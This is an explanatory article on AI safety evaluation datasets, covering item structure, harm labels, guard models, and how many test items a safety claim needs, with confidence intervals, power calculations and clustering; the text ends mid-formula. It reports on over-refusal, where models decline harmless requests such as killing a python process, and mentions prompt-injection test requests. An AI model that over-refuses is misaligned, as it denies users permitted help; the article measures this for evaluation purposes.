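# Size, turn structure and harm labels in AI safety evaluation datasets

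## What a safety evaluation dataset is and what it is used for

A safety evaluation dataset is a collection of prompts or conversations that researchers and developers use to measure how often an AI system produces harmful output or lets it through. Most target large language models, the text-generating models behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. The evaluator sends each test case to the system, collects the response, judges it by some rule and adds up the results. Tests of ability, such as translation tests, work in much the same way but use a narrower definition of a good result. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, treats accurate and fluent text as necessary but insufficient, because a safety evaluation also examines whether a model produces toxic or biased text and whether it withstands hostile users.

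What a safety evaluation dataset can show depends largely on how many test cases it has, whether each test case is one prompt or a whole conversation, and how its makers labelled harm. A benchmark is usually a dataset together with a fixed scoring method, though researchers often use the two words interchangeably.

### The parts of an item

One test case is an item. Here is an invented one, of the sort that tests whether a chatbot refuses too much.

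| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Earlier turns | The user mentions a new camera with a long lens, and the assistant explains what the lens is good for |
| Prompt | "How do I shoot my sister at her wedding without her noticing?" |
| Harm category | Violence, the kind of harm that the wording resembles |
| Stored label | Safe |
| Grading rule | Count the response as a refusal if it declines to help or gives only a warning, and otherwise as an answer |

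Every item needs a prompt, but the other parts are optional. In this example, the earlier turns establish that the question is about photography. An item is single-turn if it has one user message and multi-turn if it has several exchanges between user and system. This item is a fixed transcript, because its makers wrote the opening exchange in advance, including the assistant's half, and the tested system supplies only the last reply. The alternative is a simulated user, a model that writes each user message in response to the tested system's last reply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes tests of this type, in which policy experts write down a persona, its objectives and its tactics, and another Claude model generates the user's messages from that description. The stored item is then only the description, and each tested system gets a different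 conversation.

A harm label is any judgement stored with an item about whether the prompt, response or conversation is harmful, in what way, or how badly. Examples are the verdict "safe" and the harm category, which names a kind of harm such as fraud, self-harm or hate. Both labels in the table apply to the request. The response does not exist until someone runs the test, so a grader (a person, a model or a simple rule) has to judge it then.

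What the grader looks for depends on the purpose. Checking for refusal suits the wedding question, but with a harmful request the evaluator usually wants to know whether the response helped, which is a separate question from whether the model refused. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) labels refusal and harm separately. When a model without chat training answered unsafe prompts and did not refuse, an automatic classifier marked 62% of those responses as harmful. The other 38% were neither refusals nor marked harmful. A model can also refuse part of a request and still help. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model declined to name an injection dose but then described in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic grades conservatively on purpose, and it flagged many such responses for their procedural detail even where they discouraged drug use.

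The basic measurement is the harm rate, which is the share of trials in which the tested system gives a response counted as harmful under a stated grading rule. A trial is one run of one item. Developers often publish the share of harmless responses instead. Anthropic reports a "harmless response rate" of 94.67% for Fable 5.1 on single-turn harmful requests, which is a harm rate of 5.33%.

### Harmful requests, over-refusal and guard models

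Safety evaluation datasets have three main uses, and each needs different data. Testing whether a system answers harmful requests requires only harmful prompts and a grader. HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, measures a harm rate using only harmful requests, 400 of them in its text-only part.

The trouble is that a system which refused every message would get a perfect score. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, put this in terms of signal detection theory, a method for separating how well someone tells two things apart from how readily they raise the alarm. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a system refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then

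d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a greater readiness to refuse. Suppose that two systems each refuse 95% of harmful requests, but one refuses 5% of harmless requests and the other 50%. For the more careful system d′ is 3.29 and c is 0. For the other, d′ is about 1.64 and c about −0.82. A dataset of harmful prompts gives both the same score, since it provides no value for F.

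Gupta and Tanwisuth ran 13 models under eight kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. They used HarmBench together with XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. The kind of system prompt had a much larger effect on how readily models refused (effect size 0.286) than on how well they told safe prompts from unsafe ones (0.080). All 13 models refused more readily under system prompts that stressed refusal than under those that stressed answering. The evidence is thin for the three strongest models, which answered only 28 to 30 XSTest requests each. Still, a developer who tested on HarmBench alone could add a strict system prompt, see the harm rate fall and wrongly conclude that the model had become better at recognising harmful requests.

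Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine programming question. Tests for over-refusal use harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as the safe prompts in XSTest, because a system that answers ordinary requests may still refuse these. A system that answers everything would get a perfect score on such a test, so developers commonly report the result alongside a separate figure for harmful prompts. They can also score both behaviours together. In *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, a catalogue of safety benchmarks, Solanke (2026) points to NESSiE, whose joint measure gives credit only when a system withholds forbidden information and also provides authorised information in a paired task.

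A guard model is a classifier that marks prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, usually so that a product can block the unsafe ones. To test a guard, an evaluator compares its verdicts with stored correct labels. *TRACE* (2026), a test set for guard models, defines two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of safe items that the guard marks as unsafe, and the false negative rate is the share of unsafe items that it marks as safe. The false positive rate can't be calculated without labelled safe items. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a comparison of 14 guards on 79,331 samples, treats recall (the share of unsafe content that a guard catches) as the critical measure, on the grounds that missed harm is the greater risk. That may be the right priority for some products, but a guard that flagged every message would have perfect recall while marking every safe item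 as unsafe.

The mix of safe and harmful items also affects precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports results on 945 responses, of which only 6.5% were harmful. Fifteen extra false alarms and one extra miss lowered precision from 0.689 to 0.568. The published figures imply that the lower precision reflects about 50 correct alarms and 38 false ones, among some 61 harmful and 884 safe responses. On a set with equal numbers of each, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.95. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) introduces GuardZoo, a balanced set of 32,460 samples from nine older datasets. A balanced set is convenient for comparing guards, but it is a poor guide to how many alarms will be false in a product where harmful messages are rare.

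### The stock of datasets

In *SafetyPrompts*, the most systematic account of what was available by the end of 2024, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. They started in January 2024 with 44 datasets they already knew of, put the list on a public website and asked for additions, which brought in another 51. They found the other 49 by following references in the publications behind those 95 datasets and behind each new find. They avoided keyword search because it returned thousands of results and still missed relevant work, such as bias tests that never mention "safety". They recorded 23 pieces of information for each dataset. They included only text datasets that anyone can download, and they expect that they missed some.

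The datasets in the review range from 40 entries to 21.5 million. The smallest, ControversialInstructions, contains prompts that its authors wrote by hand to test for hate speech. The largest, WorldValuesBench, contains multiple-choice questions that a program built from individual answers to an international survey of values. Forty-two datasets have at most 1,000 entries, and 21 have 100,000 or more. Many of those 21 were produced with templates or language models. The smallest and largest datasets measure different things, so their sizes don't indicate which is better.

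Röttger and colleagues group 144 datasets by purpose, with 53 under broad safety, 33 under social bias, 25 under a single narrow risk and 23 under moral and social values. The remaining ten include data for building moderation systems. Someone who wants to test one specific behaviour therefore has far fewer than 144 datasets to choose from. Of the 144, 112 are meant for evaluation only. English is the only language in 113 datasets, and Chinese is the only language in another ten.

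Solanke's more recent catalogue, from April 2026, lists 195 benchmarks released since 2018. Of these, 165 are in English only and 170 are for evaluation only, so both imbalances remain. Solanke finds that new benchmarks peaked at 57 in 2023 and fell by 18% in 2024, and takes this as a sign that the first wave is slowing. Röttger and colleagues instead found an increase, from 43 new datasets in 2023 to 59 in 2024. The two sources use different rules and count different units, and a catalogue can lag behind recent publications, so the decline Solanke finds is weak evidence that the field is slowing. Tests of AI agents, systems that use tools and carry out tasks, are now numerous enough to have their own catalogue, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), with 45 entries.

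*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, by Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, first appeared in January 2026 and surveys 210 safety benchmarks to describe how they work. The researchers searched the titles and abstracts of preprints and papers from the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics for the word "benchmark" combined with terms such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" or "red teaming". They read the abstracts to exclude papers that did not introduce a safety benchmark, then examined the rest in batches. After 160 benchmarks, they found no new methods or patterns in further batches of 10 to 15, and they continued to 210 as a check.

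The figure of 210 therefore reflects where Yu and colleagues stopped searching, and the field may hold many more. Stopping this way works well for finding out which practices exist but less well for estimating how common each one is, and they describe their exact counts as indicative. By their count, 143 of the 210 (68%) test isolated single-turn interactions, 186 use fixed data, and 166 rely mainly or wholly on measures such as the harm rate, which give the share of trials with one of two outcomes.

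### One dataset, different claims

Whether a dataset is usable depends on the claim an evaluator wants to make and the system that claim is about, so the evaluator cannot choose one from these catalogues by size or reputation alone.

Claude Fable 5.1 had a harm rate of 5.33% when tested without a system prompt, as a programmer might use it. With the system prompt of the claude.ai website, its harm rate on the same kind of test was 0.47%, about a tenth as high, while over-refusal rose slightly, from 0% to 0.34%. A statement about the model's harm rate could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten if it doesn't name the configuration. Both sets of figures exclude the further safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products.

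It matters just as much what claim a test score is used to support. OpenAI, in an August update on its model GPT-5.6, describes a test set built from difficult real conversations in which its existing models were not yet responding well. Its earlier tests had become relatively saturated, meaning that nearly all systems scored close to the maximum. The harder set is useful for tracking progress, but OpenAI warns that its error rates do not represent average traffic. Yu and colleagues show that similar test scores can correspond to very different levels of real exposure. In published results for Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, the refusal rates were similar for sexual content (0.806) and for violence and extremism (0.848). Sexual content was far more common in a large collection of real chatbot conversations, at 5.93% against 0.79%. Multiplying each failure rate (the share of requests not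 refused) by its prevalence gives an estimated exposure of about 1.15% for sexual content and 0.12% for violence and extremism. The gap is nearly tenfold, though the figures are rough because the collection is not a representative sample of users.

Requests and responses in the same dataset can measure different kinds of error. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* includes a Russian-language test set of 156 requests and 156 responses. Every request is an attempt at prompt injection, text that tries to override a system's instructions, so the requests can measure how many attacks a guard misses but not how many innocent messages it blocks. Of the responses, 85 are harmful and 71 are safe, so they can measure both error rates for a guard that reads responses.

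## How many test items a safety claim needs

If a chatbot gives no harmful response to 300 harmful requests, an evaluator can reasonably claim that its harm rate on such requests is below 1%. The same test is far too small to support a claim that the rate is below one in ten thousand, and usually too small to show which of two good chatbots is safer.

The calculations behind these statements treat the items in a dataset as independent random draws from a large population of similar requests, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the super-population. If a system gives 3 harmful responses to 520 prompts, its harm rate on those prompts is 0.58%. If it always answers the same way, that figure is uncertain only as an estimate for requests outside the dataset. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls performance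 on the fixed items "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

Real datasets are not random samples, and many contain groups of closely related items, so the figures below are best cases.

### A test with no harmful responses

Let p be the system's true harm rate and n the number of independent trials. The chance that all n responses are harmless is

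(1 − p)^n

A system that responds harmfully to 1% of requests has a 37% chance of producing no harmful responses in a test of 100 requests. With 520 requests, the chance falls to 0.5%.

After a clean result, the same expression shows which harm rates remain plausible. The usual convention is to find the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

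If a model gives no harmful responses to n test items, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful responses is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so the bound is roughly 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, a result with no harmful responses gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174. A single harmful response would raise the bound to 0.91%.

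The table gives the chance of a clean result at several true harm rates, as calculated by Kaur, who calls it the false-certification probability.

| True harm rate | 250 items | 520 items | 2,100 items | 10,000 items | 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
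| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A system that fails once in a thousand requests will probably get a perfect score on a 520-item test. The name "false certification" is a little misleading, because these figures are the chance that an unsafe system passes. The chance that a system which passed is unsafe also depends on how common unsafe systems are.

Ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 test items with no harmful responses. Ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995, and 0.01% takes 29,956. These are minimum sizes because they assume the system produces no harmful responses in the test. A system with a true harm rate of 0.5% is under the 1% limit but has only a 22% chance of producing no harmful responses on 299 items. An evaluator who expects an occasional failure needs a larger dataset.

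### Claims about one harm category

Most datasets cover several kinds of harm, and only the items in a category count towards a claim about that category. If a dataset divides 520 items equally among ten categories, each has 52. With no failures on those 52, the upper bound on a system's failure rate in that category is 5.6%, about ten times the bound for no failures on all 520.

Finer categories leave fewer prompts in each, which makes the upper bound on each category's harm rate much looser. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, describe SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, as 440 unsafe prompts in 44 categories, an average of ten per category. Ten harmless responses out of ten are compatible with a harm rate of up to 26%. (The rule of three, which is inaccurate for samples this small, would give 30%.) BeaverTails-Eval,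 which they also used, has 700 prompts in 14 categories, or about 50 each. If all 50 responses in a category are harmless, the bound is 5.8%.

Even these bounds are too low for a claim about every category at once. A 95% bound can be wrong up to 5% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 44 bounds is wrong can be much higher. A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of claims. For 44 categories with ten items each and no observed failures, this raises each upper bound from 26% to 49%.

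Small categories are still useful for finding problems. One harmful response out of ten proves that the system can fail in that way, and a developer can start fixing the problem without knowing the exact rate. But ten harmless responses give little assurance that the system is safe in that category.

### Intervals for small numbers of harmful responses

When a few responses are harmful, evaluators usually report a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true rate in a stated share of repeated tests. The textbook 95% interval comes from the normal distribution:

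p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where p̂ is the observed harm rate. Miller recommends standard errors of this kind for evaluations in general. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept them for benchmarks with thousands of items but argue against them for smaller ones. (CLT stands for central limit theorem, the result that justifies using the normal distribution.) One of their reasons is easy to see from the formula. If p̂ is zero, the interval has no width, as if a clean result on 20 items proved that the system never fails.

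Better methods are just as easy to run. The Wilson interval also uses a normal approximation, but it calculates the error from the candidate harm rate instead of the observed one. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution over harm rates, often one that treats all rates as equally likely, and updates it with the results. Here are the 95% intervals for two small tests. They are two-sided, so the upper limit for 52 clean items is higher than the one-sided 5.6% above.

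| Method | No harmful responses in 52 | 2 harmful responses in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −0.7% to 4.7% |
| Wilson | 0% to 6.9% | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 6.8% | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely | 0.05% to 6.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% |

Bowyer and colleagues tested interval methods on 80,000 simulated datasets of 3 to 100 items with known true rates. At 100 items, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals performed well at every size, and the team recommends both. They consider Clopper–Pearson intervals too wide. That objection is fair when the aim is precision, but for a safety claim, an interval that is too wide does less harm than one that is too narrow.

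The choice of interval method matters less when the rate is not close to zero or one. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that finds 264 of 300 relevant texts. The Wilson interval for its recall is 83.8% to 91.2%, and the textbook interval is only about half a percentage point higher at each end.

The textbook interval can be unreliable for harm rates even when the dataset is large, so the number of harmful responses is a better guide to its reliability than the number of items. The simulations drew true rates evenly from 0% to 100%, but the harm rates of current systems are often near zero. With a true rate of 0.1% and 1,000 items, there is a 37% chance of seeing no harmful responses. The textbook interval then runs from zero to zero and excludes the true rate, so a nominal 95% interval contains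 the true rate at most 63% of the time.

### Detecting a difference between two systems

Testing whether a new version of a model is safer than the old one takes far more items than estimating an upper limit for one model's harm rate, because the measured harm rates of both versions contain chance error and the difference between them may be small.

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two harm rates. If each system answers its own independent set of items, the number needed per system is approximately

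n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z_α depends on the false-positive rate the evaluator accepts, and z_β on the power. For a one-sided test at 5%, which looks only for an improvement, z_α is 1.645. For 80% power, z_β is 0.842. With harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, the sum in square brackets is 0.014875 and the squared difference is 0.000025, so the evaluator needs about 3,679 items per system. A two-sided test, which also looks for a deterioration, needs about 4,670.

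| Harm rate | Items to rule it out with a clean result | Items per system to detect a drop to half that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 36 | 433 |
| 1% | 299 | 3,679 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 37,065 |

In each row of the table, detecting the drop takes about 12 times as many items. Comparisons become harder as systems improve, because when harm rates fall to a tenth of their former level, detecting the same proportional improvement takes about ten times as many items.

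Kaur applied this test to eight well-known evaluation suites, simulating 8,000 comparisons for each combination of dataset size and harm rates. The power to detect a drop from 1% to 0.5% ranged from 14.9% for the 250 safe prompts of XSTest to 59.3% for a 2,100-question part of SafetyBench. It was 18.7% for HarmBench, which has 400 prompts, and 22.6% for AdvBench. A developer who halved a model's harm rate from 1% and tested it on AdvBench would miss the improvement about three times in four. When the starting rate was 8%, half of the suites had enough power.

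Kaur acknowledges that the audit is of little use for judging the quality of any particular suite, because the calculation distinguishes suites only by their number of items. The harm rates are assumptions based on published estimates, and Kaur considers the broad pattern sound but not the exact percentages. XSTest's safe prompts test over-refusal, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety, so neither of the two extremes in the audit measures how often a system gives harmful responses. The result is best read as showing that a dataset of 250 to 2,100 independent items is too small to reliably detect a halving of a 1% harm rate with separate samples.

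### Testing both systems on the same items

Evaluators normally give both systems the same prompts, which can reduce the number they need. Some prompts are more likely than others to produce a harmful response from any system. With separate samples, one system may look worse just because it got more of these prompts. A paired test removes this source of error by comparing the two systems' results on each prompt.

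Miller gives a general sample-size formula for paired tests. With one yes-or-no result per system and item, it reduces to

n = (z_α + z_β)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

where δ is the difference in harm rates and d is the share of items on which exactly one of the two systems gives a harmful response. In the example of 1% against 0.5%, the saving depends on how far the two systems fail on the same items:

| How the failures overlap | Share of items with different results | Shared items needed |
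|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1.49% | 3,679 |
| The safer system has half its failures where the other also fails | 1.00% | 2,467 |
| The safer system fails only where the other also fails | 0.50% | 1,231 |

Pairing, which means testing both systems on the same items, doesn't reduce the number of items needed if the systems' failures are unrelated. If the safer system has half of the other's failures and no new ones, as might happen when a developer repairs some known problems, the evaluator needs a third as many items as without pairing.

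The usual paired test for yes-or-no results is the McNemar test, which uses only the items on which the two systems got different results. If the systems are equally safe, each of these items is as likely to count against one as against the other. The chance that five such items all count against a given system is 1 in 32, so five are just enough for a significant result in a one-sided test at 5%, and four are not. In the most favourable row of the table, 1,231 items yield only about six with different results. The normal approximation is slightly optimistic for so few, and the exact test requires about 1,340 items.

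Pairing therefore helps little with small datasets. With 520 items and the most favourable overlap, only two or three items are expected to have different results. The exact test then has about 12% power, lower than the 22.6% that Kaur's test gave for separate samples of the same size. With 2,100 items, pairing with the same overlap raises the power from 59% to about 98%.

*SudoBench* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle authorisation, uses a two-sided McNemar test on 45 scenarios and calculates its power from the number of scenarios with different results. To detect a significant difference, the test needs at least six scenarios to differ, all in the same direction, which amounts to 13 percentage points. *SudoBench* describes its sample as small but adequate for the effects behind its main claims. That is reasonable if those effects are large, but the sample is too small to detect a difference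 of one or two points.

Miller suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions. The suggestion comes from an example with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, in which 969 questions are enough to detect a difference of three percentage points. That minimum is sensible for tests of ability, but when harm rates are near 1%, the differences worth detecting are much smaller than three points.

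Running each item several times also improves precision. It averages out the variation in a system's answers to the same prompt, but it doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of prompts. Adding new items reduces both kinds of error. In another of Miller's examples, two answers per question reduce the variance (the squared standard error) by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

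### Whether AILuminate is large enough

MLCommons, a non-profit association that develops AI benchmarks, runs one of the largest standard tests of chatbot safety. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes 24,000 English prompts, split evenly between a practice set and a confidential set used for official grades. Each set has 1,000 prompts in each of 12 hazard categories. MLCommons reports the same total for each language and also publishes results in French.

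The top grade, "Excellent", requires that at most 0.1% of responses violate the benchmark's standard, which allows up to 12 violations across the 12,000 official prompts. The other grades compare a system with a reference based on the two best-scoring open models of under 15 billion parameters. "Very Good" means at most half the reference's violation rate, "Good" means roughly the same rate, and "Poor" means at least three times the rate.

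For the overall grade, 12,000 prompts are enough. With no violations, the 95% upper bound on the true rate would be 0.025%, a quarter of the 0.1% limit. It would stay below the limit with up to six violations. The grade is more lenient because it uses the observed rate and makes no allowance for chance. A system with exactly 12 violations could have a true rate of 0.16%. But large errors are unlikely. A system with a true rate of 0.2% would earn "Excellent" only about once in 200 tests.

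For individual hazards, 1,000 prompts are too few. Even with no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.30%, three times the limit. A system with a true rate of 0.3% in one category has about a 20% chance of producing at most one violation and earning "Excellent". To show that a category's rate is below 0.1%, MLCommons would need 2,995 prompts in that category with no violations, or about 36,000 official prompts for all 12 categories.

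The relative grades have a similar weakness. Suppose the reference has ten violations in each category, a rate of 1%. A system with the same true rate would have about a 7% chance of five or fewer in any one category, which is enough for "Very Good". Over 12 categories, it would more likely than not get at least one "Very Good" by luck. Anyone using the hazard grades to choose between systems should treat a single good or bad category with caution.

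Ghosh and colleagues say that the benchmark could fail because its sample is too small, and that they use statistical analysis to calibrate the number of prompts. They consider the automatic grader's mistakes a larger source of error than the choice of prompts, so adding prompts alone would not make the grades precise.

Of the 15 systems in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, mostly models from 2024, four earned "Very Good" and none earned the top grade, "Excellent". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also mentions only "Very Good" and "Good" grades for several frontier models. If systems improve, the benchmark will become saturated, and prompts that no system fails do not help compare them. MLCommons (2026) plans to monitor how well each prompt separates systems and to replace prompts that no longer do so with others from a reserve.

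### Where a larger dataset stops helping

An upper bound tells an evaluator which harm rates are implausible, but not how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses. Let the worrying hypothesis be a harm rate of p, and the acceptable one a rate of rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. The likelihood ratio of a clean result on n items is

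Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n

Multiplying the prior odds that the worrying hypothesis is true by Λ gives the updated odds. If Λ is 1, the result carries no information, and the closer Λ is to zero, the stronger the evidence of safety.

If someone thinks a system's harm rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, a clean result on 520 items gives a Λ of about 0.07 and lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77 and the same result lowers the probability only to about 44%, because a system with either rate would be likely to get a clean result.

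A clean result can be stronger evidence than a single harmful response. At harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, an evaluator would expect about 5.2 and 2.6 harmful responses in 520 items. A single harmful response is fewer than either, so it favours the lower rate, but less strongly than a clean result does. For 520 items and r of one half, the two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.13%. Below that, one harmful response is stronger evidence than none.

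Reaching a chosen value of Λ takes approximately −ln Λ / [p(1 − r)] items. Kaur bases the choice of Λ on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the clean result must bring Λ down to 0.01. With r at 0.5, that takes 915 items at a harm rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. Setting r to zero, so that the acceptable system never fails, and Λ to 0.05 gives the rule of three again. Distinguishing a bad system from one with half its harm rate takes about twice as many items as distinguishing it from one that never fails.

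At low enough rates, the required dataset becomes too large to build. Kaur assumes a ceiling of 100,000 independent items. With r at one half, a clean result on that many items can halve the odds of the higher rate only if that rate is above about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. Below that rate, no feasible fixed dataset provides even this much evidence. The ceiling is an assumption about cost. A language model could write far more than 100,000 prompts, but each would count as a full item only if the prompts were independent.

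Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are good enough to support useful claims about common harms, and that critics who call them worthless are wrong. Kaur also concludes that benchmarks can be several orders of magnitude too small for rare and catastrophic harms, and that developers should look for other evidence instead of building ever larger ones. The mathematics supports both conclusions, but it does not show which real harms are too rare to test. Kaur does not claim that assistance with biological or chemical weapons is too rare, because nobody has good figures for how often models provide it. Developers also rarely publish the exact counts that outsiders would need to repeat the calculation.

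The result also applies only to requests like those in the dataset. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Because the real queries came from ordinary use, the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks, and adding more items of the same kind would not show this either.

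A more promising route for rare harms is a procedure that separates safe from unsafe systems more sharply than a list of prompts can. Suppose a team of expert attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign would then provide as much evidence of safety as a clean result on about 4,400 fixed prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the team also succeeded against 85% of safe systems, five failed campaigns would provide less evidence than that single one. These percentages are illustrative, and an evaluator would have to estimate them for a real team by running it against systems already known to be safe or unsafe. The evaluator must also count an expert's hundred messages as one trial if each message is based on the reply to the last.

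## Why the item count can overstate the evidence

Suppose a dataset of 500 prompts consists of 20 requests in 25 wordings each. It provides less evidence than 500 unrelated prompts, because a system that refuses one wording will probably refuse most of the others. Statisticians call a group of related items a cluster, and they express the loss as a design effect:

DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

n_eff = n / DEFF

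Here n is the number of items, m is the number in each cluster, and ρ is the intra-cluster correlation. ρ is 0 if results within a cluster are no more alike than results from different clusters, and 1 if they are always identical. The effective sample size, n_eff, is the number of independent items that would give an equally precise estimate. In an example from Kaur, m is 25 and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is then 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 29% of the number of items, or 147 for 500 prompts. Even this weak correlation greatly reduces the effective sample size, because each item shares its cluster with 24 others.

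Kaur cautions that putting n_eff into the formulas for independent items gives only a rough answer. A system with a 1% harm rate has a 0.7% chance of a clean result on 500 independent prompts. If the prompts form 20 clusters of 25 with ρ = 0.1, that chance rises to 8.4% under a beta-binomial model, which gives each cluster its own harm rate. The shortcut treats the test as n_eff = 147 independent prompts and gives 23%. Clustering makes a clean result weaker evidence in both calculations, but the shortcut overstates how much. Under the beta-binomial model, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate after a clean result rises from 0.6% to 1.2%.

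### Templates, duplicates and reuse

HolisticBias, a test for social bias, has 459,800 cases. According to Röttger and colleagues, its makers produced them by combining 26 sentence templates with about 600 descriptions of people. That is nearly 17,700 cases per template. Adding more descriptions can't raise the effective sample size above the number of templates divided by ρ, the correlation between results on cases from the same template. If ρ were 0.1, the limit would be 260, and even at 0.01 it would be 2,600.

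This ceiling applies to claims about how a system handles sentences in general. Templates are more useful for comparing how a system treats two groups of people, because both groups appear in the same sentences and wording can't explain a difference in treatment. That may be why templates are more common in bias datasets than in others. Röttger and colleagues found them in 16 of 33 bias datasets but only 10 of the other 111.

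Datasets without templates can also be repetitive. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared the prompts within AdvBench and within HarmBench, and counted a prompt as a duplicate if its similarity to at least one other reached a chosen threshold. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts were duplicates at a threshold of 0.95, and more than 11% at 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HarmBench was less repetitive, with 16% duplicates at 0.85, compared with 3.5% in its GSM8K sample.

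Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, found far fewer near-duplicates. Pooling the two datasets and removing near-duplicates at a string similarity of 0.9 left 491 AdvBench and 385 HarmBench prompts, about 95% of the total. Different ways of counting can't explain the gap, because keeping one prompt from each group behind the 45% figure would remove at least 117 prompts from AdvBench, whereas Larsen removed 29. A duplicate count therefore means little without the similarity measure and threshold. It also doesn't measure ρ, which depends on how the tested system responds and can differ between systems.

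*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, reports the sizes of its duplicate groups, so a fuller calculation is possible. Its harm test has 200 queries, of which 38 are redundant at a similarity of 0.80. All 38 are among 66 questions about laboratory protocols, which form only 28 groups. *FUSE* therefore counts 162 effectively unique queries and concludes that an interval based on 200 would be too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11.

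The loss could be greater. As long as all 200 queries stay in the average, a group of 12 has 12 times the weight of a single query. If the queries within each group always gave identical results, the effective sample size would be n² divided by the sum of the squared group sizes, or 40,000/486, which is about 82. The interval would then be too narrow by a factor of 1.56. In that extreme case, deleting the 38 surplus queries would make the test more precise. The factor of 1.11 is right if the correlation within groups is about 0.16.

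Duplicates don't necessarily bias the harm rate. *FUSE* treats the expected average as unchanged, which is correct if the repeated requests are no easier to refuse than the others. Golchin and Wetter argue that duplication makes safety results look too good. That would follow if the repeated requests were easier to refuse, but counting duplicates can't show whether they are.

Overlap between datasets causes a similar problem, because good results on two tests with shared prompts are not two independent pieces of evidence. Of the 59 datasets from 2024 in the review by Röttger and colleagues, ten took all their entries from older datasets and another 24 took some. In 2023, only ten of 43 reused any entries. Reuse saves work, and Röttger and colleagues see the increase as a sign of a maturing field. Golchin and Wetter list StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench, SG-Bench and SORRY-Bench as derivatives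 of AdvBench and HarmBench, so an evaluator who runs several of these should check for overlap first. *FUSE* compared its 200 harm queries with the 298 prompts of another test and found no pair with a similarity of 0.50 or higher.

### Standard errors for clustered items

An evaluator who knows which items belong together can correct the interval without guessing ρ. Miller recommends the clustered standard error:

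SE_clustered = √[SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)]

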